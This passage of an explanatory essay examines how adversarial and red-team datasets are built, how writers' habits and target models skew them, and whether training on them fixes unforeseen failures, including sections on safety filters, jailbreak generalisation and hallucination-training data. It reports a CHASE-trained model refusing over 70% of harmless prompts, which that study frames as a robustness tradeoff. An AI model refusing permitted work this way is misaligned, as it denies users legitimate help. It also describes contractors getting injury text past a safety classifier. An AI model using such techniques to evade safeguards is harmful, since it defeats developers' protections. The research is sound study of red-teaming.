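Part of the gap may come from format, because one-sentence requests for harmful instructions resemble each other more than word problems with different names and numbers do. Researchers built both sets, so the figures provide little direct evidence about contractors. But people who reuse such sets, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found, tend to inherit the original's variety and its near-duplicates.

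More data does not necessarily help. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) examined prompts for testing image generators and found that larger datasets generally had lower diversity scores. Combining datasets from different sources may work better because their emphases differ. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorted the prompts in five safety benchmarks into six categories of harm and found that one benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Combining benchmarks would still cover only the harms that somebody had already thought to include.

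### The target model's imprint

The target model also shapes the examples, because it determines which attempts are kept. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers $2 for each set of up to five questions that a reading model answered wrongly. Workers fooled BiDAF, an older design, on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47%, and RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 44%. The researchers then classified 100 of the questions collected with each model, and 100 from SQuAD, an earlier dataset that workers had written without a model to beat.

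In SQuAD, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of questions, compared with 8% in the set written against BiDAF and 42% in Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. If workers had written the same mixture of questions as before, BiDAF would have had to get the other questions wrong about 15 times as often as the literal ones to produce this drop. That is possible, but the workers had also changed what they wrote. The researchers had given them on-screen instructions to avoid using words from the paragraph and to ask hard questions. The drop therefore reflects the researchers' theory of failure as well as the model's abilities.

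Other differences depended on which model the workers were trying to fool. Comparison questions, such as which of two events came first, made up 11% of the BiDAF sample but only 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. Bartolo and colleagues attribute this to BiDAF's weakness at comparisons. The larger share of comparison questions may explain why BERT and RoBERTa did better on a separate test full of comparisons when trained on the BiDAF set than when trained on either of the other two.

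Having to beat a model can also break writers' habits. Bartolo and colleagues found the adversarial questions more varied overall than SQuAD's, with fewer beginning with "when" and more asking "which", "where" or "why". However, a more varied dataset can still be less similar to the questions users ask.

Some failures are specific to one trained copy of a model. When the researchers retrained the same models on the same data, changing only the random elements of training, the new copies gave exactly the right answer to between 11% and 20% of the validation questions that the originals had failed.

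Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the model's influence without any writers. They took existing test sets and removed the questions that a chosen model found easy, repeating this with 18 different models. Since nobody wrote anything new, w stayed the same and any new skew came from the model. When they ranked the 18 models on what was left, almost every model fell, usually by several places, on the set it had itself been used to filter. (The weakest had no lower place to fall to.)

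Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in examples that people had written. Adversarial NLI is a collection of sentences that workers wrote, over three rounds, to fool a model that had to decide whether each sentence followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. On examples from the second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because they had only two target models to compare.

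Stronger target models also seem to leave a larger share of questionable examples. In the filtering experiments, human labellers agreed less about the surviving questions when the filtering model was stronger. In *Beat the AI*, at least one of three other people could give the expected answer to 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Some of the questions that none of the three answered as expected may have been valid but difficult, while others were presumably false failures.

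Adversarial NLI ought to show writers adapting to the model, because each round's model had trained on the earlier rounds. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, expected writers to try many approaches and then converge on whatever fooled the current model. If numbers fooled it, the next model would learn to handle numbers and the writers would have to try something else. One linguist labelled 3,200 examples by the type of reasoning they required. Numerical reasoning appeared in 40.8% of examples in the first round, 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third.

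This looks like the predicted pattern, but the writers also had different texts to work from. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while the third added fiction, news and other sources, where numbers are much rarer. Only 3.5% of the examples based on fiction involved numerical reasoning, compared with 39.7% of those based on Wikipedia across all rounds. The Wikipedia figure is almost exactly the average of the first two rounds, so the third round's Wikipedia examples can't have lowered it much. This suggests that the change of texts caused most of the drop. The fall from 40.8% in the first round to 38.5% in the second is small enough to be chance. The data are therefore weak evidence that writers changed their theories.

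### A few writers and a few examples

The overall distribution w is an average of individual writers' habits, weighted by how much each one writes:

w(x) = s₁w₁(x) + s₂w₂(x) + …

where s₁ is the first writer's share of the attempts and w₁(x) is how often that writer tries x. A prolific writer's beliefs count for more. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that one of 84 writers had produced 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Five of 132 writers had produced about 70% of CommonsenseQA. A common measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives CommonsenseQA the equivalent of at most ten equally productive writers.

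The writers' habits showed in their questions, and a version of BERT could identify CommonsenseQA's five most productive writers fairly reliably from the text. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower when the test questions came from writers absent from the training data than with a random split. Results for new writers were mixed on CommonsenseQA and on a much larger set with 380 writers. None of these writers was asked to fool a model, and BERT may have recognised their phrasing rather than their ideas about what makes a good question. But Anthropic's red-team data was similarly concentrated, with about 50 people making most of the attacks.

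Hiring more writers will not help much if they all copy the same examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions crowdworkers then wrote. On average, 73% of the instruction examples shared one dominant pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the collected questions. In one task about event duration, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are other ways to ask about duration.

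Some of the patterns, such as "what is" or "what did", are so common in English that workers would have used them even without the examples. Removing the examples is a better test, and Parmar and colleagues report that when this was done for two of the datasets, the dominant pattern became substantially rarer in both. These workers were writing ordinary questions, but an adversarial brief that illustrates "hard questions" with three railway puzzles would probably have a similar effect.

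Clients may keep such examples because they seem to work. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real red-teaming projects into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions included worked examples, and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Only some of the projects used examples, so other differences between the projects may explain the gap. But a client who looked only at the success rate would add examples, and might not notice if the attacks became more alike.

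The simulation also shows that naming a precise target can make attacks less successful. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and 5.3% when they were about making a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered. Human red-teamers might also ignore instructions that a program follows closely.

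### Whose beliefs does AI-written work carry?

If a worker asks a chatbot to write the prompts, the prompts may reflect the chatbot's tendencies more than the worker's beliefs. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies had fired multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but there are no figures for how much AI-written work goes undetected. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

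Much of the work Cox describes consists of rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, so the report isn't direct evidence about adversarial prompts. The retail expert who asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to defeat them is a closer case, but a mixed one, because the expert had already chosen the subject and the chatbots influenced how the prompt changed. Someone who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar still supplies the whole theory of model failure, while someone who asks for "ten questions that AI gets wrong" supplies almost none of it.

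In that last case, testing the questions on the target model would still confirm that the failures were real. But the chatbot would have chosen which weaknesses to test, probably drawing on what people have written about AI's weaknesses. If 500 workers consult the same chatbot, their 500 versions of w could become nearly identical. The client might not notice, because the work would still carry different workers' names.

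Reviewers can catch only some of this. The instructions Cox obtained tell them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI detection tools, which the document calls unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A worker who slowly retypes a chatbot's idea in plain language would show none of these signs.

### When a skewed set is the right one

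A skewed dataset may be what a developer needs if the over-represented failures are the most harmful ones. Let c(x) be the harm done by one failure on x. The total harm to users from x is then proportional to p(x) × e(x) × c(x). If a failure on topic A does 20 times as much harm as one on B or C, topic A accounts for 77% of the harm but only 14% of the failures. The skewed dataset in the first example, with 76% of its failures on A, would then be about right.

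A good defence of much red-teaming is that rare failures can do serious harm. Help with malicious acts was about 50 times as common in Anthropic's data as among the conversations that users flagged, but one useful answer to a would-be poisoner could do more damage than thousands of bad restaurant tips. Hostile users also look for weaknesses on purpose, and more people try a trick once it becomes known, so its current frequency may be a poor guide to its future frequency.

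Bartolo and colleagues make a different case for skewed data, comparing it to a magnifying glass over the examples that models find difficult. They expect it to be most useful where models already do better than people on ordinary questions. Random checks also tend to find few errors there.

Neither argument shows that a given skew is good. A flat bonus pays the same for a trivial failure as for a dangerous one, so the mix of examples will match the harm that failures cause only by luck or because the client directed workers to subjects where failures are more harmful. There is some reason to expect a mismatch with factual errors, because the mistakes workers can most easily prove are also the ones users can most easily catch. An error that takes a specialist an hour to find is less likely to earn a bonus, even though it is more likely to mislead the user.

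## Does training on such examples fix failures that the writers did not think of?

Training on adversarial examples can fix failures that the writers did not think of, but it often fixes fewer of them than training on the same number of ordinary examples. The clearest evidence comes from 2021 experiments on models that answered questions about short texts. Research on newer chatbots, which mostly concerns harmful requests, suggests that training carries over well to new requests of a familiar kind, and less reliably to new settings.

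### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, involved 984 crowdworkers. Of these, 741 wrote questions in one of three groups: one tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA, and one worked without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage, or about 50,000 per group. The base pay was $0.75 per passage, and bonuses for fooling the model could double it.

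The researchers then took the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. Every set had the same number of questions on a given passage. The first set held only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions writers had tried against BERT, whether or not they had fooled it. The third held questions from the writers who had no model.

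They fine-tuned models on each set ten times and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models answered in exactly the expected words. The figures for the outside datasets are simple averages of 12 scores.

| Model and test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on random attempts | Trained on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary questions | 68.6 | 62.4 | 47.5 |
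| BERT, questions that had fooled BERT | 33.6 | 37.7 | 34.4 |
| BERT, 12 outside datasets | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary questions | 74.4 | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa, questions that had fooled BERT | 42.9 | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa, 12 outside datasets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

The random attempts make it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes. On ordinary questions, BERT lost 6.2 points when its training questions came from people trying to fool it, and another 14.9 when the researchers kept only the successes. Selection therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss. RoBERTa lost less overall, but the proportion was almost the same. (The 6.2 points may not be due to intention alone, because the writers who faced a model also saw its answers and could earn a bonus.)

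Even 70% probably understates the effect of selection. The successful questions in the training set came from 3,412 passages, with an average of 3.3 successes out of five questions on each, so about two thirds or more of the "random" attempts must have fooled BERT. The 14.9-point loss came from replacing the remaining third, which BERT could already answer, with more questions that fooled it.

Trying to fool BERT didn't make the questions much harder for it, either. The BERT model that the writers attacked gave the exact answer to 29.6% of the random attempts and 32.5% of the ordinary questions, a gap that could well be chance. These figures come only from passages on which BERT had failed at least one adversarial question, and that selection should have exaggerated the gap. The writers' theories of where BERT failed seem to have added little difficulty, even though the writers could watch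 its answers and had money at stake.

### Failures outside the study

The 12 outside datasets are a better test of unforeseen failures, because nobody in the study wrote questions with them in mind. They include trivia, news, school textbooks and biomedical questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones, and on six of those the gap was more than ten points. On the biomedical set, it scored 35.1% when trained on ordinary questions and 23.5% when trained on successful adversarial ones.

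Adversarial examples can still help a developer who has no other new examples to add to the existing training data. The BERT model that the writers attacked had trained on 23,100 questions from real Google searches, and it averaged 20% on the outside datasets. Adding the successful adversarial questions raised the average to 29%, so they fixed many failures that their writers had not aimed at. Adding the random attempts instead raised the average to 34%, and adding ordinary questions raised it to 35%.

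The result was the opposite for RoBERTa, the stronger model, which averaged 47% after training on the Google questions alone and 42% when the researchers added the successes. Adding random attempts or ordinary questions left its average roughly unchanged. Perhaps almost any new questions help a weak model, whereas an odd selection is more likely to harm a strong one.

Adversarial data had a clearer advantage on other adversarial tests. An earlier project by Bartolo and colleagues had collected questions that fooled a different RoBERTa model. On those, RoBERTa scored 21.9% after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. Among the 12 outside datasets, adversarial training helped most often on DROP, whose writers had also tried to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on a random sample of attempts to fool a model and 24.4%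 after training on ordinary questions.

This is real transfer, since the people, passages and sometimes the target model were different. But crowdworkers trying to fool similar models probably try similar things. The result may show that training helps with examples other people wrote from the same folk theories, and it is weaker evidence about failures that no adversarial writer has considered.

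### Why the successes taught less

Few of the successful questions began with "when". In a sample of 1,130 questions from each set, 50 of the successes did, compared with 103 of the random attempts and 148 of the ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and that writers noticed this and stopped asking them. The linguists who attacked a reading model on Dynabench had come to a similar view about names and dates. If the writers were right, an accurate theory, together with the removal of failed attempts, cut the number of "when" questions available to train a new model by two thirds.

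A new model needs that practice because it does not inherit the target's skills. When the researchers added each set to the original Google questions instead of using it alone, BERT scored about 72% on further Google questions whichever set they added, so the original data had evidently supplied what the successes lacked. But on the study's own ordinary questions, BERT still scored only 52.6% after training on the Google questions plus the successes, compared with 69.0% when the added questions were ordinary.

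False failures, caused by ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, may explain part of the remaining gap. BERT's score on ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10 points over the ten runs after training on successes, compared with 0.5 points after training on ordinary questions. Noisy data would likely cause such variation, but data that is merely difficult might too.

Some of the writers' theories may also have been wrong. The writers apparently expected numerical reasoning to trouble BERT, since 18 of 100 random attempts to fool it required such reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary questions. Among 100 successful attempts, however, only 11 did. With samples this small, the difference between 18 and 11 could be luck.

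### Twenty rounds on ten passages

That study had one round of writing, so its writers never faced a model trained on their earlier questions. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, by Wallace and colleagues, tested what happens when the process continues. They took ten passages of science, biography, history and narrative from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. There were three groups of just over 100 crowdworkers, and each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. One group had no model, another faced a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers updated after every round. After the labels were checked, each group had about 7,000 usable examples.

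Eight researchers wrote 1,000 new test statements about the same ten passages, without using a model. The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, which agrees with the single-round study. Its benefits then levelled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. That was 26% fewer errors than with the ordinary data, which puts the ordinary data at about 79%. The fixed-model data gave an accuracy between the two.

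Spending the same money on ordinary examples would probably not have closed the gap. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much, so the money would have bought 40 rounds of ordinary writing, but ordinary data had nearly stopped helping by round 20.

Wallace and colleagues got a better result partly because they trained on every valid statement, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their data therefore resembles the random attempts in the earlier study, and training on those did much less harm than training on only the successful ones.

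Updating the model probably helped too, because a trick stops earning bonuses once the model has learned to handle it. The statements written against the updated model contained 25,600 different pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in an equal number of ordinary statements. Their labels were also harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the statement guessed correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary statements. These differences are modest, and labels in the fixed-model data were about as hard to guess, so they may not be the main cause.

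The narrow subject matter seems at least as important. The study collected roughly 700 usable examples per passage, whereas the earlier one had at most five questions from each group. A model can misread ten passages in only a limited number of ways, and 700 examples per passage may cover most of them. A project covering 10,000 passages at that density would need 7 million examples, and chatbot users can ask about more passages than that.

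Training fixed mistakes on statements that the crowdworkers never wrote, but only when the statements were about the ten passages. On two outside tests of the same skill, the models trained on all three kinds of data scored about the same as the original RoBERTa, which had seen none of the new statements.

Some of the benefit was also specific to RoBERTa, the model the writers targeted. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary statements and 85.8% with those written against the updated RoBERTa. The 2.7-point gap is about half as large as RoBERTa's.

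### When repeated rounds stop helping

More rounds do not always bring more improvement, even with perfect writers. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a process in which developers build a model, writers find its failures, and the failures go into the data for the next model. After each round, the new training data is an equal mix of

original data + failures of model 1 + failures of model 2 + …

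The analysis generously assumes that the writers find all the current model's failures, in the proportions in which they occur, that data is unlimited, that every label is correct, and that a perfect model is possible in principle. It also assumes that the developers are good but imperfect, so each model errs on at most a small share, ε, of whatever data it trains on. At the end, the models vote on each answer.

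Suppose ε is 1% and the original data is typical of what users ask. Model 1 then errs on at most 1% of questions. Those failures make up half of model 2's training data, so model 2 can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% limit. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of all questions. Similar reasoning gives at most 0.03% for models 1 and 3 and 0.06% for models 2 and 3. A majority vote among the three is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so it errs on at most 0.11% of questions. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε².

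After that, further rounds are not guaranteed to improve the model. Each batch of failures becomes a smaller part of the training data as new batches arrive, so a model can stay within its limit while repeating old mistakes. With 100 equal batches, it could get one completely wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems the error of the vote can stay above ε²/8 however many rounds there are.

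This is a worst case, and real projects might do better. To find out how often the process stalls, the researchers simulated it on photographs and sentence pairs, using only examples that one model had already classified correctly. They picked out each model's errors automatically, without human writers, and gave those errors more weight in the next round. Across 100 runs with photographs and 50 with sentence pairs, the average error levelled off above zero.

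Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a share ε of the questions have random labels, no model can learn those questions, so they keep coming back as failures. They soon make up a substantial part of the training data, and the models may then do badly on the questions with correct labels. A project whose answer key is wrong for 3% of questions would have this problem once its models' error rate fell below 3%.

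A more elaborate design can lower the error to a multiple of ε³. It runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the failures of the previous vote to the starting data, and then takes a vote among the three results. That requires nine rounds of data collection, and another layer would require 27.

The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw long after the third round don't contradict the theory, which assumes that writers find every failure at once. Their writers produced a few hundred statements at a time, and ordinary people like them might need 20 rounds to do what perfect writers do in three.

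Shirali and colleagues prove their limits for writers with no blind spots, an assumption that matters most for unforeseen failures. In a real project, a subject that no writer tries never enters a later batch (w is zero, in the earlier notation), and the model can keep failing at it in every round.

### Contractors against a safety filter

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one of the few studies of contracted data workers, gives a similarly mixed result. The researchers trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors, hired mainly through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge, wrote examples with injuries that the classifier would pass as safe. The researchers then retrained it on these examples, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on further examples that contractors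 wrote with a tool that suggested word changes.

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure in the final classifier, up from 13 for the original. Without it they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. Classifiers trained only on the unaided examples and paraphrases already took longer to beat with the tool, so some of the improvement carried over from one method of attack to another.

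Performance on ordinary stories did not visibly change. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random sample. But this test could hardly have shown an improvement. Even if the final classifier had missed none, that could have been chance, because a classifier with an unchanged miss rate would miss none about 14% of the time.

The longer search times do not show that few failures were left, either. Most of the examples that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones, so three rounds of adversarial training had not removed these weaknesses. The searches may have taken longer simply because the contractors had run out of ideas that still worked.

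Most of the contractors' later examples involved indirect or ambiguous injuries, such as a remark implying that somebody had died earlier. But after about an hour with the same tool, a researcher got a sentence past the filter in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers' different rules of thumb for finding failures. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told contractors to lower the classifier's score while keeping the injury, and a barely detectable injury met that goal as well as a gruesome one.

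### Safety training in newer language models

In safety training, developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests, often using examples from red-teamers. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on attacks against chatbots, tested whether this training also works on new requests by fine-tuning two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on the HarmBench test set. The success rate of attacks fell by an average of 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on a new set of tasks that the models were very unlikely to have seen, so more than nine tenths of the improvement carried over. However, the new tasks may not have been very different in kind, and new requests for a familiar kind of harm are easier to anticipate than a new kind of failure.

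An earlier result was less encouraging. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) took harmful questions that chatbots refused and used a language model to generate natural questions with related meanings. GPT-4 and other chatbots of the time answered some of these, although the questions contained no deliberate trick. Those models are old, so the result cannot show how large the gap is now, but some more recent models are still vulnerable. *SoK* reports attack success rates as high as 63% for DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B. It lists gaps in the examples used for safety training among several possible causes, but does not test which is responsible.

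The training method also matters. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning tended to fit the training prompts too closely, and reinforcement learning gave better results even when the model did not write out its reasoning first. If the same is true of factual errors, two laboratories could buy identical questions from data workers and differ in how well their training fixes failures that the questions don't cover.

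Letting an attacker find its own methods can also broaden the protection. In *CHASE* (2026), one model learned by trial and error to attack another, without templates. Training against these attacks protected the second model from a wider range of attacks than training against fixed templates did. Earlier studies had usually trained and tested on one family of attacks, so they could not have detected protection against other families.

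The model also refused many harmless requests, including more than 70% of prompts in certain safe categories, such as figurative language and innocent subjects presented as games or stories. *CHASE* treats this as a tradeoff for robustness, because many attacks use fictional framings. But a model that refuses most stories has not learned which ones are dangerous. Its behavior resembles a folk theory with high coverage and low lift, because it blocks unforeseen attacks as long as they involve fiction.

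Training without adversarial examples can also lose its effect as tests become less similar to the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and the other on documents about them behaving badly. The first copy chose the better action more often on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook, and there was no consistent difference in realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted as an agent. The comparison with adversarial examples is loose, since these models were trained on documents about AI and had no safety fine-tuning.

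A change of setting can weaken refusal too. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (October 2026) found that models that refuse a request in conversation do not always refuse it when they control a robot. The exact rates are uncertain, because the study used one wording per task and few trials in each condition, and a language model judged the simulated outcomes. A red-teamer asked to write chat messages would have had no reason to try the robot version, even with a good theory of where chatbots fail.

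## Where do the examples used in hallucination training come from?

Most published methods for reducing hallucination work without a worker guessing where a model will fail. Developers also use answers users flagged as wrong, questions a program generated from documents, and questions the model kept getting wrong. People still influence all of these sources by choosing the documents, the form of the questions and the rule for marking answers. Developers don't publish how much each source contributes to their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much workers' guesses matter overall.

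The railway question could enter a training set in four ways.

| Source of the example | How the railway question would get in |
|---|---|
| A worker's prompt | A worker suspects that models mishandle connections and writes the question |
| A user's flag | A traveller finds that the trains don't meet and reports the answer |
| A document | A program picks a page about the railway and writes a question from it |
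| The model's own answers | The model answers the question several times and is wrong or inconsistent |

The last of these is more of a filter than a source, because the questions the model answers have to come from elsewhere.

### Prompts written to provoke false answers

The clearest account of workers writing such prompts is for SimpleQA, which is a test rather than a training set. OpenAI released it in 2024 to measure how often models answer short factual questions correctly. It hired data workers, whom it calls AI trainers, to find facts on the web and write questions about them. Each question needed a single answer that nobody could reasonably dispute and that would not change over time. The trainer then saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's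 answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two trainers' answers agreed.

The finished test has 4,326 questions. A third trainer answered 1,000 of them and matched the official answer 94.4% of the time. After looking at the mismatches, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the test's questions were faulty.

SimpleQA's filter can let through questions that models usually get right. If each of four models has a 10% chance of getting a question wrong, independently of the others, at least one will fail 34% of the time. At 50% each, the figure is 94%. In contrast, the sets that did so much damage in the study by Kaushik and colleagues contained only questions that had fooled a model.

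The trainers chose the facts, so their beliefs about which facts models don't know had a lot of influence. But OpenAI's format, a short question with one undisputed answer, excluded many other beliefs about how models fail. A trainer who thought that models lose track of long documents, or misjudge which details matter to a patient, could not have turned that belief into such a question. The easiest way to fit the format and pass the filter was probably to ask about obscure names, dates and numbers.

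A developer can also choose the theory of failure in advance. For *Gemini* (2023), Google prepared fine-tuning data aimed at three behaviours: giving correct facts, keeping to a supplied source, and admitting when a question has no answer, including when it rests on a false assumption. Whoever wrote the individual prompts worked within these categories. Training roughly halved the rate of factual inaccuracy on Google's own test and raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model hedged correctly from 0 to 70%.

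### Answers that users flagged

OpenAI used complaints from ChatGPT's users to train GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model has to work only from a given text but adds something that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made without such a text.

To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, along with labelled comparisons between answers. It used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4 to give answers that scored well. To measure progress, OpenAI also reviewed flagged conversations and wrote down the correct facts where it could. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5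 at avoiding these hallucinations on the internal tests.

Users don't need a theory of failure to flag an error, since they were asking about something else and happened to notice it. But they do have to notice. In the earlier notation, where p(x) is the share of users' questions that x makes up and e(x) is the model's error rate on it, flagged errors arrive in proportion to

p(x) × e(x) × n(x)

where n(x) is the chance that a user notices an error on x and reports it. The skew in workers' prompts came from w/p, the gap between what workers try and what users ask. Here it comes from n. A traveller left on the wrong platform will know that the railway answer was false, whereas someone who asked about the causes of a medieval war may repeat a false answer for years.

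Reviewers may narrow the set further. If they can write a correct answer only where the facts are clear, errors on disputed or specialised topics will drop out. Users' mistaken beliefs can also enter the set, because some users will flag a correct answer that surprises them, and a hurried reviewer may agree.

OpenAI still tests its models on conversations in which users of earlier models reported factual errors. The test described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because the company chose conversations prone to hallucination.

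The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Sol. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, the test would contain questions chosen because Sol had failed them. Phang and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked models on questions that one of the models had filtered. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained Astra on other flagged conversations. If it did, the test would show how well Astra had learned to avoid errors that users notice, which is useful but leaves out the errors they miss.

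### Questions generated from documents

A document can supply both a question and its correct answer, so a developer can produce thousands of examples without asking anyone where the model is weak. The developer still has to choose the documents. A collection of encyclopaedia articles will yield questions about people and places, but few about how to fill in a tax return.

The form of the question matters as much as its subject. Suppose a program picks one passage at a time and asks a model to write a factual question about it. A page about a suburban line might produce "In what year did the line open?" or "Which station is at its northern end?" A question about where to change trains requires information about two lines, which may be on different pages. The program could process every railway page on the internet without producing such a question. Its designer had no theory about railways,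 but assumed that a good test question comes from one passage.

Text that the model has to rely on also makes it possible to correct some errors automatically. OpenAI did this for closed-domain hallucinations in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, using GPT-4 at every step:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, and lists any hallucinations it finds.
3. If there are any, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
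4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the two answers as a pair for training. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

The pairs teach the model to prefer the second answer to the first. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding this kind of hallucination, although the report doesn't isolate the effect of these pairs.

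No worker has to predict an error here, but the method can only find errors that GPT-4 recognises when asked. If the model misreads a contract clause in the same way when answering and when checking, the faulty answer never becomes an example of a hallucination. It could even end up as the "corrected" half of a pair. The instruction to list hallucinations also relies on its writer's idea of what counts as one.

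### Questions the model keeps getting wrong

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more direct way of finding a model's weak points. Meta took a snippet of text from the data Llama 3 had already trained on and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times without the snippet. Next, it checked those answers against the snippet and rated how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta used the question and refusal as a training example.

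Meta's method aimed to get the model to "know what it knows" rather than to teach it new facts. A worker who submits the railway question with the right route gives the model a correct answer to learn from, whereas Meta's method would use the same failure to teach the model to say that it doesn't know the route.

The word "consistently" has a large effect on which failures enter the training data. Suppose the rule required five wrong answers out of five. A question the model always gets wrong would always qualify, one it gets wrong 70% of the time would qualify about 17% of the time, and one it gets wrong 30% of the time would qualify only about once in 400 tries. Excluding most questions of the last kind may be sensible, because a refusal would be a poor response to a question the model usually gets right. But 1,000 questions with a 30% error rate produce about 300 wrong answers each time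 users ask them all, three times as many as 100 questions the model always gets wrong.

The snippet may also be wrong. If a web page repeats a myth and the model answers correctly, the judge will mark the answers as errors, and the model will learn to decline a question it could have answered. Meta noted that training text is not always correct or consistent, and collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. This brought people's beliefs back into the process, because someone had to decide which topics were sensitive and which statements were false.

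R-Tuning, a 2023 method for teaching models to express doubt, starts from existing questions with known answers instead. The model answers each question once, and the method adds a statement to the training example that the model is sure if the answer was right, or unsure if it was wrong. This takes less compute than sampling several answers, but a lucky guess will teach the model to be confident. The questions also reflect the beliefs of the people who wrote them, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose.

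These methods replace guesses about failure with a record of actual failures. A data worker who has tried ten railway questions may be wrong about railways, whereas a developer who has sampled answers to a pool of a million questions knows fairly well which ones the model gets wrong. Neither of them knows how the model does on questions outside that pool.

### When a reward replaces the examples

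In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies questions and a rule for scoring answers, and the model produces the answers. For short questions, the rule can be as simple as 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong one. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), the same kind of threshold as in the score that Vafa and colleagues used. If k is 0, a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, so the model has no reason to abstain. Whoever sets k has to judge how much a false answer harms users compared with a missing one, which depends more on the users than on the model.

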